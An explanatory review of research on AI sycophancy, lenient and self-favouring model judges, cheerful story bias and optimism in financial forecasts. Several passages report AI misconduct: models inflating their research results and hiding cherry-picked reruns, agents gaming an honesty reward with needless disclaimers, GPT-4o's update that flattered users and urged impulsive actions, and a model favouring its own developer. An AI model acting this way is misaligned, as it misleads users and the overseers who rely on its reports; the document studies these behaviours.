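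Two papers from November 2026 weaken the case that preference data causes sycophancy. A reply can match a user's beliefs because the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid in three datasets, including Anthropic's. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly preference data and the example answers used earlier in post-training each matched a pattern of internal model activity associated with sycophancy. The preference data wasn't consistently more sycophantic than the examples. People's choices probably contribute to sycophancy, but these results suggest they are unlikely to be the only cause.

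### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A worried user could therefore get a more pessimistic answer than before, so the update did not simply make the model more optimistic.

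OpenAI's first explanation was that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Specifically, training had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and promised to change training and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

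Later models had lower sycophancy scores on at least one test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. A lower score is an improvement only if the model still agrees with users who are right.

### Taking the user's side

Most requests for advice have no established correct answer, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 models with people's replies to the same requests. It measured what it calls social sycophancy, which is protecting the user's desired self-image too much. On 3,027 requests, the models validated the user's feelings 72% of the time (22% for people), avoided direct guidance 84% of the time (21% for people) and accepted the user's framing of the problem 88% of the time (60% for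 people).

The gap partly reflects the people in the comparison, since strangers answering online can be blunt. A reply that opens with sympathy may still give sound advice. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that *ELEPHANT* counts warmth toward sycophancy. To check this, it used replies that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to be as cold as possible. These replies passed *ELEPHANT*'s three tests of single replies, but most failed the *FIGS* test of whether a reply offers a suitable amount of validation. *ELEPHANT* itself says that validation can be appropriate in some contexts and that ideal behaviour is an open question.

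Warmth is a directional error only if it changes the judgment. "It's understandable that you were angry" is compatible with "you were in the wrong", and telling a founder that her disappointment is natural doesn't change the estimated chance that her firm will fail. Accepting a false premise, however, does affect the conclusion.

Another part of *ELEPHANT* avoids most of this dispute. It uses 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is at fault. In each conflict, readers had judged the original poster not at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's side. The models had to say whether the writer of each version was in the wrong. In 48% of the conflicts, they answered no for both versions.

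This is close to the example of the founder and the investor, but it doesn't separate agreement bias from leniency. A model that rarely condemns anyone would also clear both writers, regardless of who was asking. The rewritten stories may also make the wrongdoer look better than the facts allow. Asking about both people with a bystander as the user would show how much of the 48% depends on the user being one of them.

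Several of the same researchers published a study of the effects on users in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean-language account of the study, reports that people endorsed users' conduct 39% of the time and that 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often. English-language reports gave the difference as "49% more often", which would put the models' rate at only about 58%. Lee's reading fits the other figures better, because the most affirming model reached 94%, 55 points above the human average.

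The study's experiments had 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or reconcile. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so user ratings are a poor way to detect sycophancy.

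### How far current models move

A model can give way to a user without changing sides, for example by calling a doomed deal "uncertain". To capture such partial shifts, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 claims about the world. For each claim they generated 32 prompts from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view. Two other language models estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply implied. The score is the slope in

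logit(reply) = α + β · logit(user)

multiplied by 100, with a separate α for each claim. At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's. The table gives results from August 2026.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
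| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

The doubting prompts implied an average probability of 19%, and the believing prompts 78%. GLM-5.2's score of 28 means that if it would give a neutral user a probability of 50%, it would give the doubter about 40% and the believer about 59%. Fable 5 would give both of them about 50%.

The scores in the last column come from prompts in which the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms pose no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, and every model scored higher on these than in conversation. At GLM-5.2's score of 70, the doubter would get about 27% and the believer about 71%. A founder who asks for a pitch "now that we're certain to survive" may therefore get a more slanted judgment than one who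 asks about her chances.

The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. Two models wrote the conversational prompts, and every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. That difference is larger than the conversational score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark or Fable 5, so Fable's +1 doesn't establish that it never shifts its answers toward what the user wants to hear in conversation.

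### Stakes and stated forecasts

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how a user's view changes a model's forecast. They asked nine models for the probabilities of seven technological advances, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040. Some prompts added that the user worked in the field and thought the advance was coming sooner than the public realised, and others said the user was a sceptic. Each model answered each prompt 100 times. They expressed the average shift as a share of the largest possible shift in that direction, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as a quarter, because the forecast could have risen by at most 40 points.

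A DeepSeek model moved about half of the available distance toward the user's view, whether the user was a believer or a sceptic. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved only 1% to 7% of the way toward believers but 22% to 34% toward sceptics. When the shifts are this uneven, the errors don't cancel, even with equal numbers of both users. For example, a model that starts at 50% and moves 4% of the way toward 100% for a believer and 28% of the way toward 0% for a sceptic would answer 52% and 36%. Those answers average 44%, so in a pooled test the model would appear six points too pessimistic about technology.

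The lopsidedness may be partly reasonable. People tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, so an insider's doubts can be better evidence than their hopes. The test can't separate sycophancy from respect for an expert, because every user in it claimed expertise. Phan and colleagues chose the seven questions because earlier models had moved in both directions on them, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

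The other half of *CheatBench*'s sycophancy score concerns a user's financial stake. The user says they may invest in an AI company, which would pay off only if the "AI bubble" doesn't burst soon, and asks for the odds that it will. A lower estimate counts as sycophantic. But in an earlier trial, every model also lowered its estimate when the user was a short seller, who would profit from a burst, so this half of the score is weak evidence that models tell users what they hope to hear. The same doubt applies to the combined scores, which range from 9 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to 35 for DeepSeek, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 10.

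The bubble question comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which kept the user's hope the same and changed only the company they had invested in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave lower odds of a burst when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Sycophancy can't explain Claude's result, because an investor in either company wants the bubble to last. Betley and colleagues attribute the result to the model's own values, although some replies treated the question as being about the particular company, which would make the difference more legitimate.

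### The same number from someone else

When the founder said 70% and the model moved from 40% to 55%, the shift may have been justified. She knows her firm, so her opinion is evidence, and if she had mentioned a signed contract, the model should have moved further. The answer could also have moved toward 70% simply because that number was in the prompt, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A researcher can separate these effects by attributing the same number to different sources, each time in a fresh conversation.

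| What the prompt adds | Forecast (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| "A random-number generator produced 70" | 42% |
| "An analyst puts the chance at 70%" | 48% |
| "I put the chance at 70%" | 55% |

Here, 2 points of the shift come from anchoring, 6 from updating on an opinion, and 7 from the opinion being the user's. Only the last 7 points could be sycophancy, and only if the analyst seems as well informed as the founder.

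*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares the second and third rows. It gives a model the same high and low numbers twice, once as output from an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a "reliable reference source". The shift in the first case measures anchoring, and any additional shift in the second measures trust in the source. No user holds the opinion in this design, so it covers every row except the last.

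Many well-known results lack such a control. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models told "I believe the answer is X" agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *SWAY* (2026) summarises tests by Fanous and colleagues on factual and medical questions, in which objections that cited a source changed models' answers most often. A careful reader who can't check a citation should also be swayed by it, so these changes could as easily reflect gullibility toward evidence as a wish to please.

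Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, added the missing comparison between a user's opinion and the same opinion from someone else. They asked six models, most of them small, for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how conversations would end, judging the morality of actions, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third person's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds, converted into percentages for a model that starts at 50%.

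| Model | Third person's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The two small Llama models shifted their answers toward the user's opinion but not toward a third person's. GPT-4o mini shifted ten points toward the user's opinion, but it also shifted eight points toward a third person's, so a test without that control would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. The effect sizes are uncertain, because asking each question five times cut the user-specific effect in the smallest Llama by more than two thirds in log-odds. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks, in which case the first column includes some sycophancy.

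Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar comparison on newer models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed claims from an apparently credible source far more often still. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's.

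The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief moved the answers about as much as before. If the models had agreed to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. So on factual questions, the agreement comes more from giving the user's word too much weight as evidence than from flattery. This may not hold for advice or praise, since the researchers found no consistent sign that the different kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism.

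### Models that won't move

If sycophancy is largely excessive updating, a developer can reduce it by making a model less likely to change its answers at all. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a set of questions, half of which the models had previously answered wrong. On that half, the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. An ordinary sycophancy test would rank Opus 5 well ahead, even though it rejected many valid corrections.

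Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. They made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in willingness to accept these corrections were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would do well on their own score.

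Training for honesty can also teach models to appear cautious. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned, among other things, to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. A founder who gets ten warnings with every forecast is no better informed and may conclude that her prospects are worse than the forecast itself indicates.

A contrarian model, unlike a stubborn one, would move away from whatever the user believes and so have a negative Pander Score. None of the current flagship models has a negative score. Contrariness would be as hard to see in pooled results as sycophancy, because a model that gave the founder 30% and the investor 50% would still be right on average.

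## Do models judge work and people too kindly?

The models that cleared both sides of a Reddit conflict may have favored whoever was writing, or they may rarely condemn anyone. To check for general leniency, researchers have to give models work to judge without indicating which verdict anyone wants. Developers now routinely use models to grade the output of other models, which provides plenty of such cases.

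### Scores, verdicts and choices

A model acting as a judge may give a score, decide whether work passes, or choose the better of two pieces. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study, found that most judges favoured the answer they saw first, and that judges tended to favour longer answers. Comparing two answers can reveal these biases but not leniency, because one answer wins even if both are terrible.

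Scores can reveal leniency only if someone has settled what each score means. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on real tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The best two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

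Pass-or-fail verdicts are the easiest to check against human ones. Two rates matter, the share of good work that the judge accepts and the share of bad work that it rejects. A lenient judge has a high first rate and a low second one. Overall agreement with humans can hide this. Suppose that experts have found 92 of 100 pieces of work good and 8 bad, and that a model judges the same pieces:

| Experts' verdict | Model accepts | Model rejects |
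|---|---|---|
| Good (92) | 88 | 4 |
| Bad (8) | 6 | 2 |

The model's verdicts match the experts' on 90 of 100 pieces, but it accepts six of the eight pieces the experts failed. Accepting everything would match the experts on 92. The model's rejections are also unreliable, since the experts passed four of the six pieces it rejected.

This judge accepts 94 pieces out of 100 when it should accept 92, so its mean signed error is only +2 points. If half the work were bad and the judge accepted good and bad pieces at the same rates as before, it would accept about 85 out of 100 instead of 50, and agreement would fall to 60%. Someone who tested the judge on mostly good work would have no reason to expect this.

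### Agreeable judges

The example is close to a finding in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had 14 models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts had checked nearly 6,000 comments written by six of the models and found that about 7.5% were invalid, because they were wrong or described code that wasn't there. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern the researchers call agreeableness bias. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, so the judges mostly missed the same mistakes.

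Rates like these raise the scores of weak work more than those of strong work. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones would rate about 93% of GPT-4's comments as valid, when the true figure was 86.5%. It would rate 95% of Claude 3 Opus's as valid, which is almost exactly right. The real gap of nearly nine points between the two models would shrink to two. Much of the problem is therefore that the judge does not distinguish well between valid and invalid comments, since its acceptance rates for them differ by only 21 points.

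One judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of valid ones. It was better at telling the two apart, with a 37-point gap between its acceptance rates for valid and invalid comments. But because so few comments in the set were invalid, these rates imply that it underestimated the share of valid comments by about 11 points. The largest error by any single judge was also too harsh, an estimate that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid when the true figure was 92.8%.

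*Judging the Judges* (2024) measured the direction of judges' mistakes in a different way. It assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P₊, which is 0.5 for a judge with no lean. P₊ was 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, a small model built for judging. Combined with how often each judge was right, these figures imply that Llama 2 70B rejected 66% of wrong answers. GPT-4 rejected 91%, because it made few mistakes and its lean toward leniency therefore had little effect. JudgeLM-7B rejected 94%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right answers.

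### Scores at machine-learning conferences

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had three models review submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and a Llama and a Qwen model each averaged 7.9.

The human average is an imperfect standard. ICLR rejects most submissions, so a low average is partly a convention, and a model could rank papers well without following it. In that case, subtracting 2.5 points from each of GPT-5's scores would solve the problem. But the models' scores also varied less, with standard deviations of 1.0 or less, compared with 1.9 for people. If scores follow a bell curve, about 18% of the human scores would be above a cutoff of 6, compared with 79% of GPT-5's and 99% of Llama's.

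Not all language models inflate review scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most models scored papers higher than human reviewers did. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored them 1.81 points higher for ICLR 2025 and 2.43 points higher for NeurIPS 2022, another large conference. But GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower for ICLR 2025, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them lower at all three conferences in the study. The generous scores from GPT-5 and the strict ones from GPT-5.4 come from different papers and different years, so they don't prove that OpenAI's models became harsher.

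Models can also give high scores and still criticise the work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that models and people raised several of the same main weaknesses in ICLR papers. Models complained more often that a paper compared its method with too few alternatives, while people more often raised computing costs.

The effect on real conferences has probably been smaller than these experiments suggest, because a person usually submits the final score. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an analysis that found at least 15.8% of reviews at one ICLR conference were AI-assisted. Those reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

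Model reviewers may also be kinder to some authors than to others. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared their scores for papers written by models and papers written by people on similar topics. The model-written paper scored higher in 66% of comparisons and the human-written paper in 26%. If the human papers were at least as good, leniency alone would not explain why they usually scored lower.

### Essays and classroom answers

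Researchers in educational measurement have studied strict and generous examiners for a century and call the difference severity. The usual check on automated scoring is a correlation with human marks, which doesn't change if a model lowers every essay's score by two marks.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied the methods used for human examiners to more than 100,000 scores, with every model marking every essay several times. In four of five comparisons, when a model's severity drifted, its agreement with human markers changed too, so an ordinary agreement check would often have given some warning of the drift.

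*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared three ways of marking teachers' answers about how to teach their subject. The language model was the most lenient on both tasks, an older machine-learning system was the strictest, and human markers were in between. However, the study covered only one language model and two tasks. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of studies from 2022 to August 2025, found that agreement between models and human raters varied substantially across studies, so no single figure can describe how generously models mark essays.

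### A model's own work

A model that judges other models' work fairly might still favour its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

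A judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased than they are. Correcting for this reduces the average effect from 1.22 places to about 1.07.

Noise may also explain some of the result for the Qwen models, whose answers ranked lowest. A judge that ranked answers at random would, on average, put a weak answer near the middle of the list, higher than other judges would. The same noise would push a strong answer down, so it can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5. The other judges ranked Opus's answers about second on average, and Opus ranked them nearly one place higher.

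The results look more mixed when the models score answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, out of five, than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, so it was apparently strict with everyone. If judges differ only in general strictness and in how they treat their own answers, averaging this difference across the eight models cancels out the strictness, because a strict judge lowers its own difference and raises the others'. On average, the models gave their own answers 0.17 points more than the other judges did. That is small, but it could change which model a hospital chooses, because the models ranked third and sixth were only 0.13 points apart.

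Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges may therefore favour a familiar style more than a familiar name. The physicians reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished, so it isn't yet clear whether a model or its rivals judged its answers more accurately.

Earlier evidence for self-preference is weaker than it appeared. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model which answers a question wrongly may also be bad at recognising the right answer, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 41% of the time, so it showed no self-preference.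 Gemma 2 9B, tested on general requests, still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points. Across four earlier experimental designs, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality. Several of the most advanced of the 20 models tested strongly favoured their own answers, even though they could tell good answers from bad ones. However, equality was based on marks from two other models. Answers counted as equal if their average marks were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, although the two models' marks for the same answer typically differed by 0.54 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong self-preference among its judges. The bias seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

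Models can also overstate their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable achieved none, but in their write-ups both models inflated their results and exaggerated how new their methods were. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, which Fable mentioned only in passing and Sol left out.

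Choosing the best of several runs biases the result upward. If someone runs a useless method ten times, the best result will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average by chance alone. The models' working notes show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so they were not honestly misjudging quality.

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that seems more innocent in one of Epoch's workplace tasks. It gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on such tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A person therefore still has to check the work, and Astra's mistake suggests that a company can't leave the checking to the model.

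### Cheerful stories

Models tend to write happier stories than people do. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted stories by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall:

| Story shape | Human stories | GPT-4 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two story shapes that end badly made up 24% of the human stories and 3% of GPT-4's. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in model-written stories also have mostly positive relationships with each other. Cheng and colleagues found that models give warmer advice than people do.

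None of this shows that models overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Writing stories with happy endings doesn't require believing that things usually turn out well, and a factual report can combine warm wording with an accurate forecast. Researchers could test whether the wording misleads readers by removing the probability from the report and asking them to guess it. If the model had correctly given 40% and readers guessed 60% on average, the wording would have made them too optimistic.

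A preference for certain writing can affect marks more directly. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), widely used model judges rated professional human fiction below low-quality stories by models. The top models' stories had the least tension of any measured, meaning that a model could easily predict their endings. The judges tended to reward urgent language and named emotions, whether or not the story kept anything from the reader.

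Retelling can instead make the tone more negative. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarise a story, then repeatedly summarise its own summaries. Negative and threat-related content survived better than other content, as it does when people retell stories. A model that invents cheerful plots may therefore still keep the worst parts of a news report when summarising it. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, so newer models may behave differently.

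### Caution and its costs

The usual complaint about cautious medical advice is over-triage, which means sending patients to more urgent care than they need. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on emergency department decisions, such as whether to admit a patient or prescribe antibiotics. Both models were more cautious than physicians and recommended treatment for many patients who didn't need it.

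Such advice looks pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the models overestimated the risk. Let p be the chance that a patient has an emergency, M the harm of missing one, and F the cost of a needless visit. Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means that p must be greater than F / (F + M). If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is about 2%. A model that correctly gives a patient a 5% chance of an emergency should advise going to hospital, even though 95 out of 100 such patients will turn out not to have needed it.

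If the model said 5% and only 1% of such patients had an emergency, it would be misjudging the risk and would send people to hospital who should have stayed at home. Researchers need the model's probability, its advice and the patients' outcomes to tell the two cases apart. A model may also get the probability right but misjudge how bad each error is. If a missed emergency is only ten times as bad as a needless visit, perhaps because the condition is mild or the hospital is overcrowded, the threshold rises to 9% and the patient with a 5% risk should stay at home.

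The same reasoning applies to a model that judges work. In the example of the 100 pieces, four of the six rejected pieces were good and two were bad. Rejecting all six is still right if letting a bad piece through does more than twice as much harm as losing a good one. That is likely for medical answers, but it may not be for programming hints, which a student can test by running the program.

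## Are models too optimistic about companies, markets and the economy?

Finance should be one of the easiest fields in which to measure whether models are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Nobody can establish what rating a business plan deserved, but companies report their earnings every quarter and exchanges publish share prices throughout the day. Yet most studies compare a model's average forecast with another model's, with people's or with a share's past performance, and few compare it with what happened.

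Whether a model looks too optimistic can depend on what its forecasts are compared with. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share, after analysts had forecast $1.12 and a model $1.06. The model's forecast was too optimistic, but more pessimistic than the analysts'. Investors and analysts are often too optimistic, so comparing a model only with them could make it look too pessimistic when it isn't.

### From a headline to a trade

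Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) popularised a simple way of trading on a model's reading of the news. They showed ChatGPT a headline about a company and asked whether it was good or bad for the share price. Later researchers use much the same steps. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* scores the answer +1 for good, 0 for neutral or −1 for bad, and checks whether the score predicts the next day's return. A trader would buy the shares with high scores and sell short those with low ones, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China* reports that portfolios of this kind, based on Chinese news, earned between 35% and 67% a year, depending on the model.

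Profits like these show that the models can tell good news from bad, but not whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, because the trader needs only the ranking of companies. Such a bias would matter to someone who uses the average score to measure market sentiment.

To test whether a model leans toward optimism or pessimism, we need to run it on headlines that people have already labelled and count its mistakes on good and bad news separately. The mix of labels also matters. Financial PhraseBank, a widely used collection of about 4,800 sentences from company news, is 28% positive, 12% negative and 60% neutral. The table shows how a hypothetical model might score 1,000 headlines with that mix.

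| People's label | Scored +1 | Scored 0 | Scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (280) | 238 | 42 | 0 |
| Neutral (600) | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Negative (120) | 0 | 42 | 78 |

The labels and the model's scores both average +0.16, so the model's mean signed error is zero. But the model misses 35% of the bad news and only 15% of the good news, so it clearly tilts toward optimism. The errors cancel because there is more good news to miss. A model that scored a quarter of the good news and a quarter of the bad news as neutral would have no tilt, but it would look pessimistic because its scores would average +0.12. Neutral headlines are another way to check for tilt, since a model can get them wrong in either direction. A model that scores 60 of them as positive and 20 as negative leans toward good news.

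Share prices can't replace the labels, because a price can fall the day after a good headline if investors already expected the news. If most headlines are positive but shares rise only about half the time, a model that reads every headline correctly will look too optimistic when its scores are compared with returns.

Error rates split this way are hard to find. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), evaluations of financial models have mostly measured task performance and seldom tested systematically for bias. The evidence on headlines therefore doesn't settle whether models interpret financial news too favorably.

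*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether models react to the company instead of the news by comparing their sentiment scores for financial texts with and without the company's name. It finds that the name affects the scores. This isn't always a mistake, because a lawsuit that would ruin a small firm may hardly matter to a very large one, and the name shows which firm is being sued.

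Glasserman and Lin (2023) compared the results of trading on GPT's scores for news headlines with and without company names. Names could give the model an unfair advantage, because its training text might show how the share price moved after the headline appeared. But within the period covered by that text, the headlines without names gave better trading results, especially for large companies. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its scoring of the news, and that this hurt the results more than knowledge of later price moves helped them. The interference could raise or lower a score, depending on whether the company had, say, a good reputation or an old scandal.

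### Opinions about large companies

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares, when asked what to buy. The models may have named Apple simply because people who write about investing mention it often, so the finding doesn't establish that they overestimated its prospects.

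Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to find out what models think of a company when the evidence is evenly balanced. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years. For each company, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell the shares, and every reason implied a 5% change in the price. Six other models read this evidence and chose "buy" or "sell", ten times per company. The preference score was

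|number of buys − number of sells| / 10

Four of the six models scored significantly higher for larger companies. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 showed almost no difference (0.43 and 0.40). Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer large companies, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* repeats the claim.

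The score can't support that conclusion because it doesn't show whether a model prefers to buy or sell. Ten decisions to sell give the same score of 1 as ten decisions to buy. DeepSeek-V3 nearly always gave the same answer about a particular large company, but that answer could have been to sell. A model that decided by tossing a fair coin would also average about 0.25 rather than 0, because ten tosses seldom split evenly, so GPT-4.1's preferences were weaker than a score of 0.4 suggests.

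The experiment does show that some models have firmer opinions about larger companies. Lee and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models have read more about them. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) describes a related study in which the confidence of Alibaba's Qwen models varied with a company's size, valuation, risk and industry. These differences in confidence don't show optimism or pessimism either, because a model can be confident that a company will do well or badly.

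Reporting the percentage of "buy" decisions would supply the missing information about which way a model leans. But stocks have risen more often than they have fallen over most long periods, so a sensible investor with evenly balanced evidence might still buy, and 50% would not be the right standard for judging whether a model is too optimistic.

In another part of the experiment, Lee and colleagues set the argument that a recent trend will continue against the contrarian argument that it will reverse, and used each equally often as a reason to buy. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, though for two of them the difference could be chance. Even when the arguments against the contrarian side predicted a 15% price change and those for it only 5%, most models switched sides less than 60% of the time. A contrarian buys what has fallen and sells what has risen, so this preference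 is not optimism.

### The same companies seen from two countries

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked an American model, GPT-4.1, and a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1, to forecast the December 31, 2024 share price and earnings per share of nearly 5,000 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models' training text ended around the middle of that year, so neither should have known the outcomes.

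GPT-4.1's price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's on average, which is 12.5% of the average share price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher, or 68% of average earnings. It also described the companies more positively. Cao and colleagues call this pattern "foreign bias" because it is the opposite of human investors' usual preference for shares from their own country.

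The gap alone doesn't show which model was wrong, but GPT-4.1's average error was 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings. If both models' forecasts had been too low throughout, GPT-4.1's higher forecasts would have been more accurate, so GPT-4.1 was probably too high for many companies. But its forecasts may also have been more scattered, so the larger errors don't show how much of the gap was optimism.

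Missing news seems to explain the gap:

- GPT-4.1 was most optimistic, relative to DeepSeek, about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. Where American media had missed good news, it was the more pessimistic of the two.
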